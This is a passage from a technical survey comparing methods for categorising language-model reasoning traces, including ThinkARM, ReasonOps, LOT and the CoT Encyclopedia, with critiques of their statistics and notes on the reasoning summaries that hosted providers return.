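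ThinkARM's figures match only half of that last result. R1's share of analysis rose from 13% on the GSM8K problems to 31% on the olympiad problems, but its share of implementation also rose, from 30% to 36%. The studies used different problems, and "apply" may not cover the same sentences as "implement", so it is hard to tell whether their findings about the models conflict.

### Reasoning as movement between states

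A list of shares ignores order. Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, treat a trace as a finite-state machine, meaning a system that is always in one of a few states and moves between them. They use six states, which they relate to the mathematician George Pólya's four steps for solving problems:

- initialisation: restating or setting up the problem
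- deduction: calculating or drawing an inference
- augmentation: using an extra tactic, such as recalling a fact, planning, testing an example or double-checking
- uncertainty: expressing doubt or confusion
- backtracking: returning to an earlier step or to the question
- conclusion: settling on the final answer

For each pair of states, the researchers counted how often traces moved from the first to the second and divided by the total number of moves out of the first. In their machine, the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. On 50 graduate-level science questions, 90% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's moves out of initialisation went to augmentation, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort and 56% for Phi-4-reasoning.

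Shahariar and colleagues labelled every trace twice, once by sentence and once by paragraph, and merged neighbouring segments in the same state. The choice of segment affected the results for 30 competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy | States per trace, by sentence | States per trace, by paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43.3% | 30 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 67.0% | 216 | 31 |
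| Phi-4-reasoning | 73.3% | 172 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.3% | 226 | 80 |

Qwen's traces pass through 5% more states than those of gpt-oss at medium effort when states are counted by sentence, and more than two and a half times as many when they are counted by paragraph. Paragraph breaks are partly a matter of layout, so a model that often starts a new line can appear to change state more often.

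The researchers link longer sequences of states to higher accuracy in mathematics. They base this on four settings of three models, but Phi-4-reasoning was more accurate than gpt-oss at medium effort despite having fewer sentence-level states. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and the researchers report a kappa of 0.89 after two people reviewed a tenth of them. That is higher than ThinkARM's figure, but reviewers may accept a borderline label that they would not have chosen.

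### Common behaviours and useful ones

None of these profiles establishes that a frequent behaviour does the model any good. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured the two things separately. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also handle images, and where possible compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same family. GPT-4o then recorded whether each of nine behaviours occurred in each trace. For every behaviour, they calculated what they call its lift:

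```
lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent
```

Self-correction, hypothesis testing and admitting uncertainty were far more common in the reasoning models. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models, and the other two behaviours showed similar gaps. In text-only models, however, the lift was only 12 points for self-correction, 1 point for hypothesis testing and −14 points for admitting uncertainty. The behaviours with the largest lifts were ones that reasoning training had barely changed. One was confidence calibration, meaning that the model sounds as sure as its reasoning warrants. Accuracy was 99.6% when GPT-4o judged the confidence appropriate and 20.0% when it did not.

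That last pair of numbers looks too good, perhaps because GPT-4o was shown the correct answer when it labelled each trace. A judge that knows an answer is wrong will probably label a confident trace overconfident, so the label would partly reflect whether the answer was right. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o rarely marked confidence as calibrated in lucky guesses, where a correct answer followed from bad reasoning, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. The results for self-correction and uncertainty are easier to trust, because a judge can recognise "wait, that's wrong" without knowing the answer.

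The researchers also checked whether question difficulty was distorting the results. They drew eight traces per question from two versions of Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems and compared traces of the same question. Traces with self-correction had a 27-point advantage in the reasoning version and an 8-point advantage in the ordinary one. Admitting uncertainty made no difference in the reasoning version. Self-correction therefore looks more useful when researchers hold the question constant, presumably because hard questions give a model more mistakes to correct. Comparisons between model families should also hold the question constant.

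Traces also vary with model size. Among reasoning models in the Qwen3-VL series, which handles images, the share of traces containing an admission of uncertainty fell from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion. A researcher who compared a small Qwen with a large model from another family could easily mistake this effect of size for a difference between families.

### Graphs of claims

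Labels describe what each segment does, but not which earlier segments it relies on. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) convert traces into graphs that show these dependencies. The graphs resemble the graph of steps for the school-play sum, except that each node is a single claim, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is 9".

The study uses 21 logic puzzles played on grids. GPT-5.2 extracts the claims from a trace, with help from fixed text patterns, and GPT-5-mini looks for earlier claims that support each one. A program then checks claims about the grid against the puzzle's rules and solution, so no language model has to judge whether they are true.

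To summarise a graph in one number, Berdoz and colleagues imagine a fixed quantity of "flow" entering equally at all the claims that have no premises. It moves along the arrows, dividing equally wherever a claim supports several others. Their efficiency score measures how concentrated the flow is:

```
efficiency = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

V = number of claims in the graph
C = smallest number of claims that states the solution
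H = −sum of p × log p, where p is each claim's share of all the flow
```

H, the entropy of the flow, is largest when every claim carries the same amount. The score should be near 1 for focused reasoning and lower for diffuse reasoning.

If each line of the terse solution to the school-play problem is treated as one claim, the solution forms a small graph. This example is an illustration, not one of the researchers' puzzles.

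```
Adults: 168   ──┐
                ├──> Total: 231 ──> Left over: 181
Children: 63  ──┘
```

Half the flow enters at claim 168 and half at claim 63. All of it then passes through 231 and 181, in that order, so the four claims carry ½, ½, 1 and 1. Dividing by the total of 3 gives shares of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, so H is 1.330 with natural logarithms. The solution is a single claim, so log C is 0, and log 4 is 1.386. The efficiency is therefore (1.386 − 1.330) / 1.386, or 0.041. Adding the false start at 276 as a fifth claim that leads nowhere lowers the efficiency to 0.037.

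The score falls with the false start, as it should, but the formula gives a very low score, 0.041, to a solution with no unnecessary steps. If the model had skipped the separate line for children and written 168, then 231, then 181, every claim would carry the same flow, so H would equal log V and the efficiency would be exactly 0. Berdoz and colleagues describe low entropy as flow concentrated on a single path, but their formula gives a single path the highest possible entropy. The efficiency score is higher when several lines of reasoning meet at a few claims. That may suit grid puzzles, where many clues combine to settle one cell. It would be misleading for problems that need one calculation after another, so extending the method to mathematics, as the researchers suggest, would require a different score.

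Within the puzzles, the graphs add some information beyond length and accuracy. Berdoz and colleagues analysed 85 solved instances of Tents, a puzzle about placing tents beside trees, from Qwen3, DeepSeek and Kimi models. Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05), but longer traces tended to have more checking relative to the reasoning that supported the solution (0.53). Ten failed traces averaged less than half the efficiency of the solved ones. Two correct traces from one Qwen model on the same puzzle could also produce very different graphs, one focused and one sprawling. Comparisons of families or versions therefore need several traces per question.

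The arrows are the weakest part of the graph. The researchers checked 200 of the inferences by hand and found 75.5% fully correct. The most common fault was a missing premise. The efficiency score also depends heavily on whether the graph includes claims that simply state the solution. In a test on one trace from each model, efficiency was between 0.82 and 0.95 with those claims and mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 without them. The ranking changed too. Qwen3 scored lowest by a small margin with the claims included, and DeepSeek scored lowest without them. Two studies that treat these claims differently could therefore report efficiency scores for the same traces that are not comparable.

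### Scoring the parts of an argument

Berdoz and colleagues need puzzles whose claims a program can check. Kim and Yang (2026) score the form of an argument without checking whether its claims are true. Their paper is also called *TRACE*, but it is unrelated to the record format of that name. Six of their eight labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In his scheme, data support a claim, a warrant explains why they do, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier limits the claim's strength, and a rebuttal gives conditions under which the claim fails. The other two labels, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people regulate their own thinking.

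A small classifier, trained on about 100,000 sentences that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had labelled, can give a sentence several labels at once. The trace's score is then a weighted average:

```
score = 0.7 × validity of sentences + 0.3 × coherence of transitions
```

The first part of the score measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. A backed-up evaluation scores 1, and a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5. The second part rewards some transitions, such as data to claim, and penalises others, such as monitoring to qualifier. Hedging therefore lowers the score by design, so a model family trained to sound cautious would do worse even if its reasoning were just as good.

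The classifier's agreement with human labellers was modest. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences and reached a kappa of 0.67 with one another. The classifier did best on qualifiers and worst on warrants, which writers often leave unstated.

Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.74 between score and accuracy across seven models and 39 benchmarks. Much of this correlation may come from differences between benchmarks, since easy questions tend to produce both tidy arguments and correct answers. The link looks weaker when models are compared on the same questions. On two years of the AIME competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical scores, 0.582 and 0.581, but Claude answered 32% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 92%. On GSM8K, where every model got at least 95% right, scores ranged from 0.591 to 0.751. The score seems to reflect a model family's writing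 style more than how well it reasons.

### Where the label sets fail to line up

Pooling the many labelled traces available would be useful. The table maps three of the label sets onto one another according to their published definitions. The mapping is approximate because annotators also rely on examples and context.

| What the model writes | ThinkARM | Shahariar and colleagues | Nyandwi and colleagues |
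|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question at the start | Read | Initialisation | No label |
| Rereads the question later | Read | Backtracking | No label |
| Outlines an approach | Plan | Augmentation | Planning |
| Works out the problem's structure | Analyse | Deduction | No single label |
| Does a calculation | Implement | Deduction | No label |
| Tries another approach | Explore | Augmentation | Hypothesis testing |
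| Double-checks and finds no error | Verify | Augmentation or backtracking | No label |
| Finds an error and fixes it | Verify, then Implement | Backtracking, then deduction | Self-correction |
| Says it is confused | Monitor | Uncertainty | Uncertainty acknowledgement |

The studies' categories differ most on checking. ThinkARM gives it a separate category. Shahariar and colleagues' definitions put "Let me double-check the earlier calculation" under augmentation, but "Let's calculate the 3rd step again" under backtracking, so two nearly identical sentences get different labels. Augmentation also includes planning and recalling facts. Nyandwi and colleagues count a check only if the model changes something as a result. Applied to the same careful model, the three schemes would give different estimates of how much it checks.

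Merging categories into broader ones solves only part of the problem. ThinkARM's Analyse and Implement together roughly correspond to deduction, but they cover two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's tokens, and the behaviours researchers most want to compare are in the remaining third. Researchers cannot divide Augmentation among Plan, Explore and Verify unless the annotator saved its subtypes.

The units also differ, as they did between Gandhi and colleagues' figures and those in *Critique-GRPO*. ThinkARM reports shares of tokens, Shahariar and colleagues count states after merging repeats, and Nyandwi and colleagues record one yes or no per trace. Researchers can pool the traces and relabel them with one set of categories instead of pooling published figures, which is a good reason to publish traces as well as counts. If relabelling is too expensive, they could label a shared sample with both sets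 of categories and measure how often each category in one set corresponds to each category in the other. They would need to do this for every model family, since the correspondence may vary with a family's writing style.

### The case for borrowed theories, and what they miss

Labels from a theory have a large advantage for comparison because adding a new family to the sample, or a new version of an old one, does not change the definition of a category such as verification. Last year's figures therefore remain usable if the annotator and procedure have not changed. Such labels also make a human baseline possible, as in Kargupta and colleagues' study. Researchers can also find that the labels don't fit the traces. Schoenfeld's categories could have been scattered evenly through the traces, but they fall into an order, which is some evidence that they describe something real in the text.

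The main objection to fixed categories is that a list written for people, or for last year's models, has no place for behaviour that nobody expected. ThinkARM's annotator must assign every sentence to one of eight categories, so new behaviour would be counted under an existing category. Kim and Yang's classifier can leave a sentence unlabelled, but their method then discards it as filler before scoring the transitions. Shahariar and colleagues include a subtype for unforeseen tactics, but they report results for augmentation as a whole, which also covers routine planning and checking. None of these profiles would show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero switches between English and Chinese, which is obvious to anyone reading its traces.

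This is a serious gap for someone watching for the effects of an update, since they may need to find habits nobody expected. A "none of these" label would help if researchers kept the sentences given that label and tracked how common they were from one version to the next. If the sentences became more common, researchers would know that something had changed, but they would still have to read them, or derive new categories from them, to find out what.

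## Studies that derive their categories from the traces

Researchers can also derive categories from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list. They usually have a program group similar pieces of text, or ask a language model to describe the patterns it finds. Either method can pick up behaviours that no theory predicted. But the categories depend on which traces were used, and they may reflect a model's phrasing more than its reasoning.

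### ReasonOps

ReasonOps is the method that produced the seven labels Lee and colleagues applied to 44,662 traces from twelve models. The models belong to six families, and the questions cover mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The method relies on the idea that the first words of a sentence often signal its purpose, as in "let me verify" or "so the answer". It has four steps:

1. A program takes the first three words of every sentence, ignoring numbers and symbols.
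2. It keeps only openings that pass three filters. An opening must occur in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks, and all its words must be among the 2,000 most common in the collection. This leaves 5,464 openings.
3. An embedding model turns each opening into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A clustering algorithm, K-means, sorts the openings into K groups. It starts with K centres, assigns every opening to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.

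K-means needs the number of groups in advance, so the researchers tried every value from 6 to 11. For each value, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted a fresh sample of passages into the groups, and the researchers measured how well its sorting agreed with the clustering.

| Number of groups | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.558 |

They chose seven, which had the highest kappa.

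| Label | Typical openings | Intended function |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me verify" | Starts a new piece of thinking |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Adds a caveat or complication |
| Grounding | "I need to", "looking at" | Refers to the question or known facts |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "yes" | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesising | "so perhaps", "for example if" | Considers a tentative possibility |
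| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible error |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | States a condition the solution must meet |

Labelling a new trace then requires only a lookup table of sentence openings. A sentence with a listed opening starts a new segment, which runs until the next such sentence. This doesn't require running a model on the text, so a program can label the whole collection in under two minutes. The table's labels also stay the same over time, whereas an annotator model's labels may change if its provider updates it.

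However, the lookup misses a lot. In the longer school-play trace, it would label "Let me check" as Initiating, but it would label the correction that begins "Wait, the children" only if that exact opening had passed the filters, which is unlikely. It would probably give the terse trace no labels.

To test whether the labels make sense, the researchers gave three language models the name, description and twelve most common openings of each group, and had them sort 350 new segments. The models chose the ReasonOps label for 70% to 76% of the segments (kappa 0.65 to 0.72), compared with 14% expected from guessing. But a model could do well by matching the start of each segment to the openings it was given, so the result is good evidence that the groups have recognisable wording but weaker evidence that the segments do what their labels suggest.

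### The claim of a universal vocabulary

All seven labels appeared in every model and on every benchmark. Lee and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning falls into a common set of categories, regardless of subject or the model's training and architecture.

The filters account for part of this result, because they remove openings specific to one subject and those that remain are bound to occur across subjects. The groups are also so broad that a model writing long traces in English could hardly avoid any of them, since it would have to avoid every phrase like "wait", "so perhaps" or "we need to". A stronger test would be to derive the groups separately from two halves of the models and check whether the same seven emerged. The researchers repeated the naming of the groups 30 times and got fairly consistent descriptions, but they kept the groups themselves fixed.

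There is also little reason to think that the traces naturally divide into seven categories. If the researchers chose that number using 50 passages per category, as they did in the later validation, each kappa would have a standard error of almost 0.03, so seven categories could easily have scored higher than nine by chance.

A more serious problem is that small differences in wording can change the label. "I need to" is a typical opening for Grounding, and "we need to" is a typical opening for Constraining. The researchers report that Kimi models use a lot of Constraining, while the Claude models and Grok-3-Mini use a lot of Grounding. This could reflect a difference in how the models approach problems, or it could mean that Kimi models tend to write "we" where the others write "I".

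The paper's example of a labelled trace adds to the doubt, because at least four of its 14 labels seem wrong by the researchers' definitions. In the trace, a distilled R1 model looks for the integer roots of a polynomial. The opening restatement of the task is labelled Inferring. Two sentences that begin with "Therefore" and state conclusions are labelled Hypothesising and Qualifying, and a statement that the model has factored the polynomial is labelled Constraining.

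Labels may also be misleading. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 Backtracking passages in context. In 85.4% of them, the model that wrote the trace was rechecking a single calculation or fact, and in only 1.6% did it abandon its strategy. Gandhi and colleagues use "backtracking" to mean dropping an approach that has failed, so the two sets of figures describe almost entirely different behaviour.

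Lee and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between models is limited, because label frequencies partly reflect how particular models tend to write. They also worked only in English. The evidence supports a repeatable method that needs few resources for counting how English-language traces introduce their steps, but it is far from establishing a universal vocabulary of reasoning.

Other attempts at clustering have had the same problem with wording. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) grouped 2,000 traces about logic problems to see whether the groups matched a set of strategies. The best grouping had a silhouette score of 0.088, where well-separated groups usually score above 0.5. The groups followed recurring terms such as "clause frequency" and "setting true" rather than the strategies.

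Clustering the model's internal activity might avoid this. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) splits traces into sentences and looks for recurring patterns in the model's activations for each one. Some patterns corresponded to reflection and backtracking, and strengthening or weakening them changed how much the model reflected or backtracked. But the method requires access to the weights, which rules out most hosted models. Each model also has its own internal patterns, so researchers would still have to match them across families.

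### Lists built to tell two models apart

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, have a language model propose the categories. Their method, LOT (short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), builds a separate list for each pair of models:

1. An annotator model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads one trace from each model on the same question and describes how the reasoning differs. Its descriptions become the first categories.
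2. The annotator labels more traces with these categories.
3. The researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts which model wrote a trace from its labels.
4. They try the regression on new pairs of traces. When it makes a mistake, the annotator learns which model wrote which trace and proposes further differences. The process then returns to step 2.

It stops when 20 consecutive attempts add nothing to the list, or when it reaches a set limit. The researchers replaced the models' names with codenames such as "Omelet" so that the annotator could not rely on prior knowledge of the models.

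They applied LOT to 24,444 traces from twelve open-weight models, on questions about science, mathematics and code. For pairs that differed greatly in size, base model or speciality, the regression identified the source of 80% to 100% of new traces, compared with 50% by guessing. Models with a shared base were harder to tell apart. The table gives the accuracy for AceReason-Nemotron-14B against five other models.

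| Other model | Relation to AceReason | Science (GPQA) | Maths (MATH-500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Also built on Qwen | 73% | 76% | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | Also built on Qwen | 78% | 79% | 92% | 82% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AceReason's starting point | 90% | 65% | 95% | 84% |
| Magistral-Small | Built on Mistral | 88% | 92% | 91% | 88% |
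| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Built on Phi-4 | 100% | 92% | 95% | 93% |

A shared base has a visible but modest effect. The third row is the most relevant to updates, because AceReason is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after further reinforcement learning. LOT distinguished the two models well on science and code, but not on MATH-500. A test of an update's effects could therefore give different results depending on the questions it uses.

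Some of these figures are imprecise. One of the five datasets, from the AIME competition, had only 15 test questions, or 30 traces. An accuracy of 80% on so few traces is compatible with a true value between about 63% and 90%.

All the figures in the table are based on counts of how often each behaviour occurs in a trace. When Chen and colleagues recorded only whether each behaviour occurs, accuracy on the science and competition questions fell sharply. For AceReason and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GPQA, it dropped from 90% to 58%. They suggest that models may use similar strategies on hard questions but differ in how often they use them. Trace length could also explain the drop, because a model that writes longer traces will have higher counts of most behaviours. They do not say that they adjusted for length.

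The categories are more specific than those in ReasonOps. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training consisted only of coding tasks, tried to solve 20% of the MATH-500 problems by writing Python functions. Qwen3-8B used code-related reasoning on 2%, and only to interpret diagrams that the question gave as code. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked that its answer had the required format, perhaps because training rewards an answer only if a program can extract it. The fixed lists in the previous section have no category for either behaviour.

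LOT can also find differences between models with similar accuracy. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both answered about 98% of one set of coding questions correctly, but Qwen3-14B used more steps to run the code on example inputs, while QwQ-32B used more to consider what the input parameters did.

Chen and colleagues warn that LOT's list of differences may be incomplete. If two models differ in five ways and two of those are enough to tell them apart, LOT stops searching once it finds those two. This makes it less useful for finding everything that changed in an update, because an obvious change in style could hide a subtler change that matters more.

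The lists are also not fully independent of earlier theories, because the annotator's instructions include Gandhi and colleagues' four labels as examples. The annotator was told to look beyond these labels, and it clearly did.

Random variation seems to be a smaller problem. Five runs of LOT on one pair of models produced 93 categories, which fell into 17 themes. Eleven of these themes appeared in at least four runs. Accuracy averaged 97.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

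Using a separate list of categories for each pair of models makes it hard to compare many models at once. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and "redundant evaluation" may be defined differently in the list for two Qwen models than in the list for Qwen and Phi. Researchers could combine the lists and relabel every trace with the combined list. LOT's annotator already marks sentences that fit no category, so researchers could also check how much the combined list left out.

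### The CoT Encyclopedia

*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes each trace by a series of choices between opposites, such as "top-down" or "bottom-up". To find these choices, the researchers gave GPT-4o traces from three models and asked it to suggest ways in which reasoning can vary. It made 4,057 suggestions, many of them near-duplicates. The researchers embedded the suggestions, grouped similar ones, and used the silhouette score to choose the number of groups. They kept the most central suggestion from each of the six groups. GPT-4o then wrote a guide to each choice and classified every trace.

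The table shows the share of MATH-500 traces for which GPT-4o picked the second option.

| Choice | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down or bottom-up | 36.8% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Focused or broad | 55.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| Inductive or deductive | 10.4% | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Sequential or parallel ideas | 17.0% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| Checks against data or hypotheses | 69.6% | 61.4% | 64.2% |
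| Iterative or immediate clarification | 14.4% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

R1-Distill differs from QwQ and s1.1 most in how broad its approach is. On breadth, it differs from QwQ by 0.46 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. QwQ and s1.1 look almost the same. The one clear difference the paper reports between them, on clarification in MATH-500, seems to be a copying error. The paper gives 14.4% for QwQ and 4.3% for s1.1, but in the other comparisons these are the figures for R1-Distill and QwQ.

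One row implies that about 90% of the mathematical traces use inductive reasoning, from examples to a general rule. This is hard to believe because competition-style problems mostly call for deduction. Either GPT-4o used these terms unusually or the two options are swapped. Researchers still need to check that a category derived from the data means what its name suggests.

Four human annotators each reviewed 25 traces and judged the analyses reasonable in 92% to 97% of cases, compared with 51% for analyses that used Gandhi and colleagues' four labels. No two annotators saw the same trace, so there is no way to tell how often they would have agreed.

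Lee, Kim and colleagues also argue that the four older labels distinguish models poorly, since they found almost no differences with them. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the labels may have been adequate, and that recording them only as present or absent may have lost information. In the AceReason comparisons, Chen and colleagues identified the source of 56% to 64% of traces on average when they recorded only whether each of the four behaviours occurred, and 72% to 81% when they counted the behaviours.

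The two studies' findings on model size also seem to conflict. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had nearly identical profiles, while Chen and colleagues could distinguish Qwen3-0.6B from Qwen3-32B with 80% to 93% accuracy. But LOT searches for any features that distinguish two models, whereas the six choices are broad summaries of many traces. Two models can have similar summaries and still differ in details such as how often they repeat themselves.

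For anyone tracking model updates, the most useful finding is that the answer format of training problems affects how a model reasons. The researchers trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with either multiple-choice or free-form answers. On a separate benchmark, the free-form version wrote "wait" 8.76 times per response, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice version. It tended to follow one line of reasoning and check it repeatedly, while the multiple-choice version surveyed several options early on. Changing the answer format shifted the profiles by up to 1.5 standard deviations, while changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge shifted them by less than 0.2. A developer could therefore change a model's reasoning style considerably just by presenting similar training problems in another format.

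The researchers also used the profiles to improve answers. When a response was wrong or unsafe, they asked the model to try again in the style that most often went with good answers. This fixed 14% to 64% of those responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 10% to 47% when the model tried again without any instruction.

Like LOT's lists, the choices depend on the material. When the researchers used safety benchmarks, GPT-4o's suggestions led to new choices, such as whether the model tries to prevent risk or engages with it. This makes the method flexible, but profiles from different sets of questions can be compared only if they use the same choices.

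### Many traces on one question

The methods so far pool traces from different questions. A narrower technique looks for recurring steps in hundreds of traces on a single question. In one exploratory project, researchers generated 1,000 traces for each of seven questions, mostly with gpt-oss-20b, and cut them into short steps. An embedding model grouped steps with the same meaning, and a language model decided borderline cases. Each trace then became a path through a graph of common steps.

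An early version of the grouping method merged any two steps that resembled each other, which produced long chains whose first and last steps had little in common. The researchers fixed this by requiring each new step to resemble every step already in the group.

To test whether the graphs were useful, they cut about 100 traces per question partway through and had the model finish each one 150 times. They then used the graph to predict how often the model would reach the right answer. On six test puzzles, these predictions were about as accurate as those of Gemini 3 Pro when given 20 example traces. Neither did very well compared with guessing 50% every time. The graph predictions were more accurate than similar predictions made without grouping, so the grouping seems to preserve some real information.

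A second version looks for whole strategies. A language model reads about 100 traces, lists the strategies, and picks keywords that reveal each one. A program then searches all the traces for the keywords. One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model could convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two, or use the fact that each base-16 digit takes up four binary digits. In many traces, the model switched repeatedly between the two, often to check the result.

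The researchers used this version to compare two model families on an algebra problem. gpt-oss-20b often finished the arithmetic and then returned to an earlier strategy to check its work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly alternated between two strategies and never used one that relied on a quadratic equation. This comparison is closer to measuring a difference in reasoning than counting "wait" would be, because it concerns the mathematics the models used. It also holds the question constant and draws on many traces per model. But every question needs its own list of strategies, so a general comparison of two families would require many separate graphs.

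### What source identification proves

The main evidence that derived categories reflect something real is often that they can be used to identify which model produced a trace. The ReasonOps classifier identified the correct model for 79.9% of traces and had an average AUC of 0.987. For each model, the AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random trace from that model higher than a random trace from another model.

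The classifier used 117 structural features, such as each label's share of the whole trace and of each quarter, and how often one label followed another. It also used 8,000 features for the words in the phrases that open each segment. Lee and colleagues did not report how well either set identifies models on its own, so their result does not show how much wording and structure each contribute. The labels alone matched the combined features at predicting which answers were correct, but that is a different task from identifying models.

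The number 8,000 is puzzling, because the openings that passed the filters can contain at most 2,000 different words and the researchers describe a procedure that counts single words. The phrases may therefore have included more of each sentence than its first three words. Even a test with only the 117 features would not test structure alone, because the labels come from the openings.

A cleaner test would change the wording and see whether the classifier still works. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did this with ordinary responses rather than reasoning traces. They gave 799 prompts to eight models from different families and trained classifiers on different aspects of the text. They then removed the beginnings and endings of the responses, along with formatting, capitals and punctuation. In the hardest condition, a language model paraphrased the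 responses before these removals. Random guessing would be 12.5% accurate.

| Information used | Original | Stripped | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, length and repetition | 52.4% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| Words and letter sequences | 80.1% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| Embedding of the whole response | 66.0% | 50.9% | 41.9% |
| All of these | 81.4% | 67.0% | 55.9% |

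Wording was the best single clue in every condition. Layout, length and repetition were much weaker, and stripping the text halved their accuracy. If traces behave like ordinary responses, phrases probably account for much of ReasonOps's success. But the classifiers still identified more than half of the paraphrased responses, so some of the signal survives a change of wording. Nobody seems to have run the same test on traces.

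LOT goes further towards separating method from style, because its annotator names and describes what a passage does. If only one of two models writes a Python function, they differ in method, whatever wording they use. But the annotator still reads the original text, so style may influence its annotations without being mentioned in them.

The ReasonOps classifier mislabelled R1-Distill-Llama-70B as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in 41% of cases and made the reverse error in 29%. The two have different base models, but both were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The classifier rarely made errors outside a few closely related pairs. Since most other models in the study did not share the resemblance between these two, it is stronger evidence than ThinkARM's profiles that distillation passes on something specific.

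Because the models are easy to identify, the finding that ReasonOps labels predict correct answers is also harder to interpret. The researchers compared attempts at the same problem, but the attempts came from all twelve models, some of which are right more often than others. A program that recognised the stronger models would therefore score above chance even if it could not tell good reasoning from bad. Comparing only attempts by the same model would rule this out.

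Studies differ in how well they distinguish closely related versions of a model. ReasonOps misclassified Kimi K2.5 as Kimi K2 in 10% of cases and K2 as K2.5 in 5%, so the two models' traces were usually distinguishable. Modarres and colleagues had more difficulty telling Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B by their ordinary responses, identifying the right version 66.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

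In all these studies, the researchers already knew the models were different and trained the classifier on labelled traces from each. A test for an unannounced update would label traces by date, so its null test would also have to compare traces from two dates.

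## Hidden text, settings and annotators as sources of false differences

Differences between two sets of traces can come from the models, but also from what the providers chose to show, how the researcher set up the requests, or mistakes in the labels. Any of the last three can make two models that reason alike look different, or make one model seem to change when its weights have not.

### What each provider returns

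OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold raw traces from ordinary users of their hosted models, but they differ in what they send instead.

| Models | Most that a user can read | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary | No reasoning text |
| gpt-oss, run on the user's own computer | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Claude 4 models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models | Summary | Empty field |
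| Gemini | Summary | No reasoning text |

OpenAI and Anthropic can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, and so does Google, according to its *Gemini thinking*. Developers cannot read the encrypted block, but they send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the company's reason for showing only summaries.

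A model can reason without returning a summary of its reasoning. Google warns that a simple request may produce no summary even when the user asks for one. According to a reply written on OpenAI's behalf in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 sometimes sends none, particularly when the request includes tools. An analyst who recorded o3's missing summaries as traces with no checks would underestimate how often the model checks its work.

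Summaries can also change while the model stays the same. According to the same reply, OpenAI had introduced a new summary system for its GPT-5 models and planned to extend it to o3. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one summary setting had stopped returning anything. The available settings also vary by model. OpenAI's guide, as quoted in that thread, lists a concise summary for one model and a detailed one for o4-mini.

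Anthropic's summaries differ between Claude versions. In versions up to Opus 4.6, the first few lines of the returned text are more detailed than the rest, but Claude Mythos Preview's text is a summary from the first token. A researcher comparing the two could conclude that the newer model wrote less detailed openings, even if both models' raw traces began the same way.

### Were the Claude traces in ReasonOps raw?

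ReasonOps describes its Claude 4.5 traces as raw, which conflicts with Anthropic's documentation. Lee and colleagues took the text from the thinking blocks that Anthropic's ordinary interface returns. The sample code in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an earlier guide that covers both Claude models, prints Sonnet 4.5's text from these blocks with the label "Thinking (summarized)". Anthropic offered full traces only to customers who contacted its sales team, and Lee and colleagues mention no such arrangement.

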